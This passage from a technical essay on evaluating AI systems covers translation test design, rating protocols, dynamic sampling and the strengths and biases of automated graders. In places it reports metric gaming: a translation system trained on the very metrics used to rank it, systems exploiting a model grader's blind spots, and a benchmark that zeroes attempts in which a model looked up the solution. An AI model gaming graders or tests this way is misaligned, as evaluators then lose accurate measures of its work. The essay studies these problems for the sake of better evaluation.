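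Selected items also don't represent ordinary use. Suppose a tenth of the texts that a company translates are hard. Model A makes a serious error on 30% of the hard texts and 2% of the rest, while model B makes one on 40% of the hard texts and 0.5% of the rest. A does better on a test of hard texts, but B does slightly better over all the company's texts, with an error rate of 4.45% against A's 4.8%. A company choosing between them needs a random sample of its own texts, or at least to know how common the hard ones are.

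Some texts are hard to translate only because they are badly written. Every system will translate a garbled sentence poorly, and nobody can say what a good translation would look like. Proietti and colleagues found no sign that Sentinel-src favours texts with many errors, but they checked this on texts that the WMT24 organisers had already vetted. The result might be different on an unfiltered pool of web pages, so the manual check at WMT25 was important.

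Sentinel-src favours long texts, and its predicted difficulty had a correlation of 0.66 with length. A long text offers more chances to make a mistake, so its translation may score lower even if nothing in it is especially hard to translate. Long texts also take raters more time to read.

Another option is to alter texts until they become difficult to translate, which *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) examines. In *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues object that examples made or found by programs designed to break translation systems are often unnatural. They instead asked people to submit texts, images, audio and video that leading systems translate badly, and had a second person review each submission. The first release contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. They say the benchmark isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user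 would experience.

### Profiling strengths and weaknesses

Evaluators can find out what a system does badly by sorting the test items into categories and reporting a score for each. The simplest categories are subject areas. In HardMTBench, the average score across systems was 92 for finance and 76 for history, where the texts are full of personal names, old official titles and classical language. Developers can see from these scores that systems do worse on history, but not which errors are responsible, because a translation of a historical text can go wrong in many ways.

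A challenge set is more specific, because each item targets one known source of difficulty. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) used 465 items covering 55 linguistic phenomena in 13 categories. One item is "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow." A translator into Russian can't copy its structure and has to work out that the skiing cleared the snow.

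Each item is pass or fail. A program recognises right and wrong translations that the linguists have anticipated, and people judge the rest, which at the start was 45% of the outputs. The ten systems did best on ambiguous words, averaging 97%, and worst on idioms and other fixed expressions, averaging 80%.

Yandex's system rose from eighth in the main WMT25 human ranking to the top group on the challenge set, while Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from second to the middle group. Manakhimova and colleagues suggest that scores on their test depend on precise handling of difficult details, whereas scores in the main contest also depend on natural style and coherence over a whole document. Both rankings can be right, and a buyer who translates contracts may care about different qualities from one who translates magazine articles.

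Some weaknesses show up only when results are split by category. Another WMT25 challenge set contained product reviews written in the first person. First-person English doesn't mark the writer's gender, but Russian and Serbian often do, so a translation system has to choose. Kocmi and colleagues report that most systems used masculine forms more often. A few looked balanced overall, but only because they used mostly masculine forms for some products and mostly feminine forms for others.

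Most protocols record only errors, so strengths are easier to overlook. In an extra analysis of nine English-to-Serbian translations at WMT25, a researcher also marked exceptionally natural passages. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the largest share, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation. It also had errors in 9.6% of its words, more than the leading systems. A developer could conclude that GemTrans needs better grammar more than better style, although only one person made these judgments.

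Rubrics can supply categories too. Every example in the Last Translation Benchmark has one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy. One source sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Under the rule for this example, the grader must check for that mistake.

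If the evaluator labels each rule by type, such as gender, idiom or terminology, the pass rates show which types the model fails most often. The same method works for office tasks, where some criteria cover following instructions and others cover layout. But like any rubric, the rules can miss unforeseen faults. A translation that gets the nurses' gender right but turns 100 metres into 1,000 would still pass the gender rule.

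### How categories widen the error bars

Each category contains only part of the sample, so its score is less certain than the total. For a pass rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a system passes 90% of 465 items, its pass rate has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. If the items fall into ten equal categories, each has about 46, and the margin for a category with the same pass rate is 8.6 points, because dividing the sample by ten makes the margin √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. Measuring each category as precisely as the full set would take 465 items per category, or 4,650 in total.

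Pairwise comparisons lose precision in the same way. A study with 1,052 comparisons will usually detect a 55% win rate. If the comparisons are split evenly into ten categories, each category has about 105, which is enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 66% or higher.

Comparing two models on ten categories separately also makes a false difference more likely. If the models are equally good in every category and the evaluator tests each one at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. The usual correction is to test each category at the 0.5% level instead. To keep 90% power, each category then needs about 1.6 times as many items as testing at the 5% level would, so the whole study has to be about 16 times as large as one that compares only the total scores.

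Real categories are rarely equal in size. In the English–Russian challenge set, the largest has 94 items and the smallest, on the meaning of verbs, has seven. The biggest gap between any two systems in any category was in the smallest one, where Wenyiil passed all seven items and UvA-MT passed three. That 57-point gap comes from just four items. If two equally good systems differed on four items, one of them would pass all four and the other none one time in eight. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so a gap like this is likely to appear somewhere by chance.

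An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing a few broad categories before seeing any results and giving more items to the ones that matter most. Small categories can still suggest what to test next. If a system fails four of seven items on verbs, a linguist can read the four translations, guess what they have in common and write 100 new sentences to test the guess. The linguist should not count the original seven again, because they drew attention partly by chance and would make the weakness look worse than it is.

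## Getting more information from each hour of human grading

Evaluators can also save money by changing how raters work. At WMT25, raters judged one translation at a time, and every system in the human evaluation received the same number of judgments per segment. WMT planned to change both practices for 2026.

### Showing several translations at once

A rater who grades three translations of a news story on separate screens may have to read the original three times. In contrastive ESA, which Zouhar and colleagues introduced in July 2026, the rater sees several translations of the same document side by side. The rater marks and scores each one as in ordinary ESA, except that scores go in steps of five. An error in one translation can also draw attention to the same problem in the others. Each translation gets its own score, unlike in a pairwise comparison, so evaluators can still rank systems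 by average score.

To test the method, professional translators graded ten English-to-Japanese translations of each of 38 documents, nine by machines and one by a person. For each document, a rater saw one, two, three or four translations per screen until they had graded them all. A second group of raters repeated the work. Two of the translations appeared twice, to check whether raters gave the same text the same score.

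| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters (points) | Gap between one rater's two scores (points) | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Stability is the average rank correlation between the ranking from a random subset of the data and the ranking from the full data. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and produced the least disagreement between raters.

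Keeping track of more translations seems to add work, since shared reading alone can't explain these times. If it could, the times for one and two translations would imply about 45 seconds of shared reading and 33 seconds of work on each translation. Raters would then take 48 seconds per segment with three translations per screen and 44 with four, but they took 54 and 59. The saving also depended on the material. With three translations per screen, the time per segment fell by 47% for news and 29% for videos, but not at all for social media posts. The social media result may be a fluke, since raters were faster on those posts when they saw two or four translations.

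The main benefit of showing three translations per screen is speed, because each judgment was probably no better at telling systems apart. Disagreement fell by 15%, which would have cut the number of judgments needed by about 28% if nothing else had changed. But the systems' average scores also moved closer together. The gap between the best and worst systems fell by 17%, from 22.4 points with one translation per screen to 18.7 with three. The differences between systems therefore shrank about as much as the noise, which would explain why stability hardly improved.

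Raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on the screen, so they may have saved some of the time by searching less for errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%. Raters may have stopped marking trivial faults once they saw worse ones nearby, or they may have missed real errors. Without a list of the true errors, the experiment can't show which happened.

The 31% saving also depends on the baseline. Contrastive ESA has a longer tutorial and describes what each score range means. Zouhar and colleagues tested these changes with one translation per screen, in a smaller experiment with different raters. Raters took 167 seconds per segment, compared with 151 under ordinary ESA, but they marked more errors and disagreed less. If the same slowdown applies in the main experiment, showing three translations per screen saves about 24% over ordinary ESA.

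A translation's score can depend on the other translations shown with it. On average, a translation scored about half a point lower when it shared a screen with a stronger one. With three per screen, the estimated drop was 0.6 or 1.4 points, depending on how the researchers measured the strength of the other translations, and the two best systems were only 0.6 points apart. Grouping translations at random keeps any one system from repeatedly appearing beside stronger translations by chance. Weak systems will still appear beside stronger ones more often, which slightly exaggerates the gap between them and the best systems but shouldn't change the ranking.

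Other changes to the rating process have produced smaller or less certain gains. Zouhar and Kocmi had ten bilingual raters use both Pearmut, the software chosen for WMT26, and Appraise, an older program. Raters took 124 seconds per translation in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, but the times varied so much that Zouhar and Kocmi describe the two as similarly fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) proposes a protocol that divided a set of systems into seven significantly different groups, one more than ESA did. The paper also found that different protocols ranked the systems inconsistently.

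### Grading the best systems more often

Giving every system the same number of judgments wastes effort if the aim is to find the best one. WMT25's automatic cut avoided some of this waste, but it could have removed a good system that the automatic metric underrated. For 2026, WMT's organisers planned to replace the cut with dynamic sampling, which means sampling the weaker systems "less and less".

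*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* describes one version. People first grade five outputs from every system. A program ranks the systems by score, then picks one at random to grade next, with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be picked as the runner-up and 15 times as likely as the system in 15th place. People grade the chosen system's output for the next item in a fixed queue, and the program updates the ranking. Since every system goes through the same queue, evaluators can compare any two on the items both have completed.

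Suppose there are 15 systems and enough money for 1,500 judgments. Equal sampling gives each system 100. Sampling in proportion to 1/rank would give the leader about 452, the runner-up 226, the third system 151 and the last one 30, assuming the ranking stayed the same throughout and ignoring the initial round. Graders could then compare the two best systems on 226 shared items instead of 100, but the two worst on only 30.

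The researchers simulated this method on human scores from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025. They compared the ranking from part of the data with the ranking from all of it, using a rank correlation that gives most weight to mistakes near the top. The next table converts their correlations into the share of pairs in the wrong order, ignoring ties and averaging over budget sizes.

| Sampling method | Wrong pairs, weighted towards the top | Wrong pairs, all counted equally |
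|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| By 1/rank | 2.5% | 5.8% |

Dynamic sampling removed about a third of the weighted mistakes but made the full ranking slightly worse. It did about as well as a method that could look up the complete results before choosing each judgment, so more elaborate rules for choosing the next system may not do much better.

The ranking improved, but it still didn't clearly separate adjacent systems. The average p-value between them fell only from 0.47 to 0.45, far above the 0.05 needed for significance. The complete human scores are also noisy, so a ranking that matches them more closely isn't necessarily more accurate.

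Sampling by 1/rank can waste judgments too, because it keeps choosing the leader most often even when the leader is far ahead. Another rule in the same paper estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the right order, then picks the system for which one more judgment would raise that certainty most. In the simulation it did about as well as sampling by 1/rank, and it can quickly collect the missing judgments for a system that is added late.

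WMT used dynamic sampling for its 2026 human evaluation. Machine Translate's programme page for the conference, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Organisers can't measure the savings from a live evaluation as they were measured in the simulation, because they have no complete set of grades for comparison. They could instead grade every system on every item in a few languages, then simulate dynamic sampling on those grades.

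### Correcting for unequal sampling

A simple average can be unfair when people grade some systems on more items than others. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard text and 90 on an easy one. People grade system B only on the hard text, and it scores 65. A's average is 75 and B's is 65, even though B did better on the only text they share.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* corrects this by assuming that

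score = quality of the system + easiness of the item + noise.

A program finds the values that best fit the scores people have given, uses those values to predict the missing scores, and then averages every system over the same items. In this example, B scored 5 points higher than A on the shared text, so its predicted score on the easy text is 95. Its corrected average of 80 puts it ahead of A.

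If the queue is in random order, the simple average is usually adequate. The correction matters when evaluators sort the queue, for example to put the most useful items first. In the simulation, with an easy-to-hard queue and simple averages, dynamic sampling put 7.6% of pairs in the wrong order by the weighted measure, compared with 6.4% for equal sampling. The correction reduced the error for dynamic sampling to 4.9%. Sampling by 1/rank had its lowest error, 1.9%, when it used the correction and the queue started with the items that were hardest relative to their grading time. Equal sampling with that queue put 2.9% of pairs in the wrong order.

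The correction assumes a text is equally hard for every system. The WMT24 scores fit this poorly, since different systems' scores on the same texts were only weakly correlated. Many of the prediction errors will cancel out over a large set, but not if the texts a weak system never reached are ones it would have found unusually hard. The formula can also predict impossible scores. If A had scored 98 on the easy text, B's predicted score would have been 103.

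A separate problem is that early results determine how often each system gets graded later. A good system may do badly on its first five items by chance and drop to 15th place, where it gets only about 2% of the following judgments. Every system keeps some chance of being picked, so enough judgments would eventually correct the ranking, but the money may run out first.

For the same reason, Zouhar and Kocmi warn that ordinary significance tests are strictly valid only when the choice of what to grade doesn't depend on earlier scores. One correction they suggest is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each judgment's weight by the probability of collecting it. A judgment with a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be collected. This reduces the bias but can add noise, because a few heavily weighted judgments may dominate a system's average.

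Combining dynamic sampling with contrastive ESA can also bias scores against the leading systems. Pearmut can put systems of similar quality on the same screen so that raters compare the leaders directly. Because systems score lower beside strong ones, this grouping mostly penalises the leaders, while a middling system appears beside others of its own level. Evaluators could limit this bias by still choosing the systems at random for some screens.

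Raters may also become stricter as the evaluation goes on, because they see better and better translations. Weak systems get a larger share of their grades early, so stricter grading later would mostly lower the scores of strong ones. Evaluators could detect this by having raters regrade a few early translations near the end.

### Marking errors in advance

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, and a program can do some of this searching. In one protocol that Pearmut supports, an automated grader marks likely errors in a translation before the rater opens it. The rater removes false marks, adds missing ones and then scores the translation. A model grader could also write a critique for the rater to check. This is more useful for a legal memo or a piece of code, where the fault may be a missing argument rather than a wrong word.

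Whether a program's error marks help a rater depends on how carefully the rater still searches for other errors. Suppose a rater working alone finds 70% of errors and a program finds 60%. If the rater keeps all the correct marks and searches for the other errors as carefully as before, they find 70% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 88%. If they only review the program's marks, the total drops to 60%. To match the 70% they find alone, they need to find at least a quarter of the errors the program missed.

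In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the controlled experiment described earlier, a model's suggestions swayed crowd workers' labels but did not make the workers faster. The workers were labeling subjective content, which involves little searching. Professional translators have to search a text for errors, so they might save more time when a program marks errors for them. They might also copy the program's suggestions less, since an error in a translation is often easier to verify than a subjective label.

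Copying is especially harmful when the program finds some systems' errors more easily than others'. Suppose two systems make the same number of errors, but the program detects 80% of one system's and 40% of the other's. If raters accept its marks, the first system will appear to make twice as many errors. Hiring more raters won't fix this, because they all start from the same marks. The shared marks will also make raters agree more, which could make the assisted grades look more reliable than they are.

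Time per marked error is a poor measure of success because a rater who accepts ten suggested marks in a minute takes only six seconds per error, whether or not the marks are correct. A better test would randomly assign raters to work with or without the suggested marks, on translations whose errors a careful panel has already listed. The evaluator could then compare the time taken, the real errors found and the false marks accepted.

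Evaluators can also watch for copying during an ordinary evaluation. Pearmut lets them add attention checks, such as an error the rater must mark or a deliberately damaged translation the rater must score lower than the original. If evaluators left the program's marks off some of these known errors, they would catch raters who have stopped looking for errors themselves.

### How far the savings go

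A 31% saving lets graders make 1.45 times as many judgments in the same hours. The number of judgments needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the preference margin between two models, so the saving is used up when the margin shrinks by about a sixth (a factor of √0.69, or 0.83), for example when a 55% win rate becomes 54.2%.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other methods. The figure for choosing items is based on the best rule from the WMT23 study described earlier. That rule needed 71% as many judgments as random selection. The figure for dynamic sampling is the increase in shared items for the two best systems in the 15-system example.

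| Method | Judgments for the same hours | Reduction in margin covered |
|---|---|---|
| Three translations per screen | 1.45 times | 17% |
| Choosing informative items | 1.41 times | 16% |
| Dynamic sampling, two best of 15 systems | 2.26 times | 33% |
| All three, if the savings multiply | 4.6 times | 53% |

Together, the three methods would save enough grading time to cut the margin by slightly more than half. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the methods partly conflict. Contrastive ESA saves time when several systems are graded on the same item, but under dynamic sampling the leader moves ahead to items that the others haven't reached. In the example, half of the leader's 452 items have no translation from the runner-up to show beside the leader's, unless the evaluator makes extra judgments.

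Dynamic sampling also doesn't help a developer with only two versions to compare. The other two methods would at best double the number of judgments, which is enough to detect a 30% smaller margin. Detecting a 51% win rate takes 25 times as many judgments as detecting a 55% win rate.

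## What automated graders get right and wrong

Even with the best protocols, people can't grade tens of thousands of long outputs, so evaluators use programs for much of the work. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score the official WMT26 test data, which took 68.2 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 10.7 million of output. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the scoring would cost about $365, roughly as much as four of GDPval's expert comparisons.

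The types of grader differ in what they check.

| Grader | What it checks | Cost and speed | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows the rules | Usually seconds to hours of computing, after someone writes the proof in a formal language | Whether the theorem means what people intended, and whether it matters |
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the expected results in chosen cases | Usually seconds to minutes of computing, after someone writes the tests | Untested cases, readability, fit with the rest of the project |
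| Trained metric | How an output compares with others that people have scored | A fraction of a second per passage, after training on many human grades | Kinds of error that were rare in those grades |
| Model grader with a rubric | Whether an output meets each written criterion | Seconds to minutes, often for cents, after experts write the rubric | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Model grader without a rubric | How good an output is, or which of two is better | Seconds to minutes, often for cents | Errors that the grader can't recognise |

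### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow a fixed rule. A proof checker verifies each step, so its result is reliable even for a long proof that nobody has read. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but people need to read the rest to check them.

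A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when writing the formal version, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could then disprove it, and the checker would accept the disproof. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them. For example, a model could prove anything about even primes greater than 2, because there are none.

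Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement, including the definitions it relies on, with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. Evaluators can also do this comparison in advance by choosing a set of problems and having mathematicians approve the formal statements. The checker can then grade any number of attempts.

A proof checker can't show whether a result matters, because it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or solves a famous problem. If models choose their own problems, mathematicians still have to decide which model's results are more valuable.

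### Unit tests and what maintainers accept

The audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected working code. Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the project.

METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models, compared passing tests with being ready to merge in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests, but none was ready to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review changes by later models that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, but the models had no chance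 to, so these figures may understate how useful the models would be in practice.

This gap can change a ranking. Suppose model A passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge half of its passing changes, while model B passes on 50% and maintainers would merge 70% of its passing changes. A scores higher on the tests, but B produces mergeable changes on more tasks (35% compared with 30%).

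FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's code changes. Cognition built its 132 tasks with maintainers of open-source projects, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Hidden tests check each change, and a model grades it against a rubric. An attempt scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking, or if a program that scans the model's actions finds that the model looked up the solution. The best score reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1%, so the benchmark still has room to measure better models.

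Maintainers do their part of this work once, and a program can then grade every new model. But the grade is still a prediction of what the maintainers would decide. For example, a change might meet every criterion but duplicate a function the project already has.

Tests can also check for damage. AutomationBench, a set of office tasks in simulated business software, has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails it must not break. In Artificial Analysis' version, breaking any guardrail reduces the task's score to zero. A model that updates the right customer's record but deletes another customer's would get no credit, but only if the task's writer had anticipated deletions and included a guardrail against them.

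### When systems train on the metric

Unit tests can't measure translation quality, so machine translation researchers have long used automatic metrics. Older ones, such as chrF, count the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Trained metrics predict the score a person would give.

The WMT25 automatic ranking combined three trained metrics with two model graders for most language pairs. This ranking placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 pairs that people later graded. The human raters put it level with the leader in only two, Italian and Korean. They ranked it second for Czech and Russian, so it was a strong system, but the automatic ranking overrated it.

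Automatic and human evaluations differed most for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian. A metric that doesn't take the target language as an input would probably not detect this substitution.

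Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to score well on a larger version of XCOMET, one of the trained metrics in the ranking, and on GEMBA, the prompt that both model graders used. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may explain the discrepancy. A metric's score reflects quality plus the metric's errors, and training for a higher score increases both. Suppose a developer generates many translations of each text and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and the metric's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality.

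Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give some direct evidence for this effect in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They measured how well each metric's ranking of translation systems matched the human ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. When they left out systems that had optimised for metrics, the score for COMET-22, a trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the score for chrF hardly changed (0.789 to 0.786).

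Training on metrics can't fully explain the gap between metric and human rankings, though. For English to Maasai, the organisers used a version of chrF as the only automatic metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on it too, but sixth with human raters.

### Model graders and older metrics

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automated graders against the WMT25 human scores. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 14 language pairs. One column shows how often a grader ranked two translation systems in the same order as the human raters. The other shows how often it agreed with a rater on whether one translation of a text was better than, worse than or tied with another.

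| Grader | What it reads | Systems: matches people | Single translations: matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 83.9% | 35.2% |
| YiSi-1 | Reference and translation | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| chrF | Reference and translation | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| COMET-22 | All three | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 57.3% | 49.4% |
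| Sentinel-src | Source only | 47.6% | 19.3% |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other grader, but it did slightly worse on single translations than Sentinel-cand, which is not given the source text.

Some of this weakness probably comes from ties. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the rater also scored two translations equally, which happened in about 19% of pairs. A grader that picked a winner at random for every pair would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of the total. Claude 4 did worse than that, most likely because it gave many translations identical scores.

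Random errors on single translations cancel out over hundreds of texts, so a grader can judge single translations poorly and still rank translation systems well. COMET-22, by contrast, beat GPT-4.1 at judging single translations but was much worse at ranking systems, as one would expect if it consistently overrates some of them.

Newer model graders may also be better on single translations. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere's researchers compared automated graders with people on 24,000 segments in ten languages that had been graded for the company. GPT-5.4 ordered 51.0% of pairs the same way people did, compared with 44.9% for the trained metric xCOMET and 43.7% for spBLEU, which counts matching phrases. At WMT25, spBLEU had beaten GPT-4.1 on single translations by 55.1% to 48.9%.

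The two studies used different graders, texts and languages, any of which could explain the reversal. WMT25 included languages such as Bhojpuri that have little training data. Cohere's human grades are internal, so outsiders can't check the result. Both studies support using a strong model grader to rank systems in well-resourced languages, but a single score from such a grader deserves less trust.

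The choice of grader can greatly change a system's rank. *North Small Translate* scored 14 systems with a model grader and with xCOMET. Google Translate came last with the model grader but third with xCOMET. The two graders' scores came from different test sets, so the graders may not account for all of the difference.

Developers can exploit a model grader's errors too. When Cohere used a model grader to train its translation system, some scores improved, but translations into a few languages with little training data got worse. The researchers blame the grader's weakness in those languages for the decline.

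### Model graders with a rubric

A rubric breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, the grader receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can reliably check whether the answer gives the required figure, but it won't detect an error in another figure unless a criterion covers that figure.

Artificial Analysis's legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, has 120 tasks, such as writing memos and summarising depositions. When the legal software company Harvey asked experts to choose between two thorough documents, they often decided by looking for hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. The rubric didn't capture these well enough, so the current version adds a separate check. One model lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model reviews each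 listed statement. A task scores zero if the response contains even one serious hallucination.

That check compares the work only with the case documents. It doesn't cover references to statutes or court decisions, so it wouldn't catch a memo that relies on a repealed rule.

Long rubrics also magnify small grading errors. The median Harvey task has 55 criteria, and a judge must pass every one for the work to count as a full success. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria and these errors are independent, perfect work passes only 0.99⁵⁵, or 58%, of the time. To pass perfect work 95% of the time, the judge can wrongly fail only about one criterion in 1,000. A low score on such a test may partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

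### Why agreement with experts is not enough

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader based on GPT-5 that compares two deliverables without a rubric. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 publicly released tasks, because it had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main graders.

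The small five-point gap doesn't show that the automated grader is useful, because a useless grader could come close to 66%. For example, a program that always chose the human professional's work couldn't distinguish between models, since it would give them all a win rate of zero. But it would agree with the experts at least 61% of the time on GPT-5, which won or tied 39% of its comparisons, and at least 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o, which won or tied 12.5%.

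Even a good agreement rate says little about whether a grader ranks models correctly. Let f be the share of comparisons that the grader wrongly awards to the model, and g the share that it wrongly awards to the human. Then

agreement = 1 − f − g,

measured win rate = true win rate + f − g.

A grader can agree with experts equally often on two models and still rank them in the wrong order, because agreement doesn't show which side the errors favour. Suppose model A truly wins 50% of comparisons and model B wins 45%, and the grader agrees with experts on 80% of the comparisons for each. If its errors on A are balanced, A's measured win rate stays at 50%. If its errors on B all favour B, B's measured win rate rises to 65%, which puts the worse model 15 points ahead.

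Grading more outputs won't fix this, because it reduces only random error. To trust the ranking, an evaluator has to estimate f − g separately for each model, which requires some human grades.

### Self-preference, order and length

Models often favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and they link this to self-preference. Experts also agree less with one another on strong models, so lower agreement alone would be weak evidence of self-preference. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader favoured OpenAI's models, or by how many points.

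At WMT25, the UvA-MT team took self-grading further by entering the same model as both translator and grader. The grader scored each translation by the probability the model assigned to it. Lavie and colleagues found that these scores put only 46.8% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did, slightly worse than chance. Self-preference may be part of the reason, but probability could also be a poor measure of quality for other systems' translations.

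Self-preference isn't always large. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for Harvey LAB-AA and found minimal bias towards each judge's own model family, but it still averages their verdicts as a precaution. Averaging reduces a judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own family a win rate of 60% against an equally good rival and the other two are fair, the panel's average is 53.3%.

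Some graders also favour whichever answer comes first or last. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model grader to ignore the order, labels and length of two translations. Such an instruction may help, but randomising the order is safer. If a grader picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons, random order gives each model an equal chance of winning those comparisons. The measured gap between the models' win rates then shrinks by a fifth, so detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons.

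Randomising the order of the answers doesn't correct a grader's bias towards longer ones. In PARIKSHA, both model graders and people tended to prefer longer answers, so human grades aren't a perfect standard here either. Artificial Analysis adjusts its scores on the health test HealthBench for length, but this risks penalising an answer for including advice that the patient needs.

These biases may do less harm where answers are clearly right or wrong. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy when correct answers were available. This is reassuring for factual questions, but it doesn't show how well graders rank slide decks or legal strategy, which have no answer key.

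### GDPval-AA and graders weaker than the models

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval that uses models instead of experts as graders. Each model works on the 220 open tasks with tools such as web search and a code sandbox, and has up to 250 turns per task. A program pairs submissions from two models, hides the models' names and randomly labels the submissions A and B. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) chooses the better submission. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video.

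The first comparisons are spread evenly over models, tasks and judges. Later ones focus on models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative. A statistical model turns the results into ratings on a chess-style scale and allows for some unreliability in the judgments. It can correct for random mistakes, but not for a preference that the judges share.

GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, so its ratings can't show whether a model matches human professionals. The top models' ratings are also too close to rank them reliably. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of 25 to 27 points. On an ordinary chess rating scale, a 9-point lead means a win rate of about 51%. More automated judgments would reduce the uncertainty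 only to a limited extent, because each model completes the same 220 tasks once.

The judges are also worse at the tasks than the best models they grade. Claude Opus 5, at its highest setting, was 15th on the leaderboard, 136 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. With that gap, it would lose about 69% of direct comparisons between the two. The other two judges weren't in the top 15.

A grader weaker than the models it grades can still be useful, because checking work is often easier than doing it. But it can rank models wrongly when one model's errors are harder to spot than another's. Suppose one model makes serious errors in 20% of its reports and the grader catches half of them, while another makes serious but subtler errors in 30% of its reports and the grader catches a quarter. The measured error rates are then 10% and 7.5%, so the worse model ranks first.

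*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to study GDPval tasks. The grader agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons involving the model GLM 5.2, or 72%. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but with only 32 comparisons, the grader's true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The study also counted ties as wins, which makes agreement easier.

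Zeinali and colleagues also compared three small graders from different companies, and each pair gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. Agreement between model graders is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because models trained on similar text may miss the same errors.

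## Combining a few human grades with many automated ones

If people also grade a small random sample of the outputs that a model grader has graded, the evaluator can measure the grader's bias and subtract it.

### The corrected estimate

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 discharge letters written by a model and wants to know what share are acceptable. A model grader checks all of them, and doctors check a random 200. The table compares their verdicts on those 200 letters.

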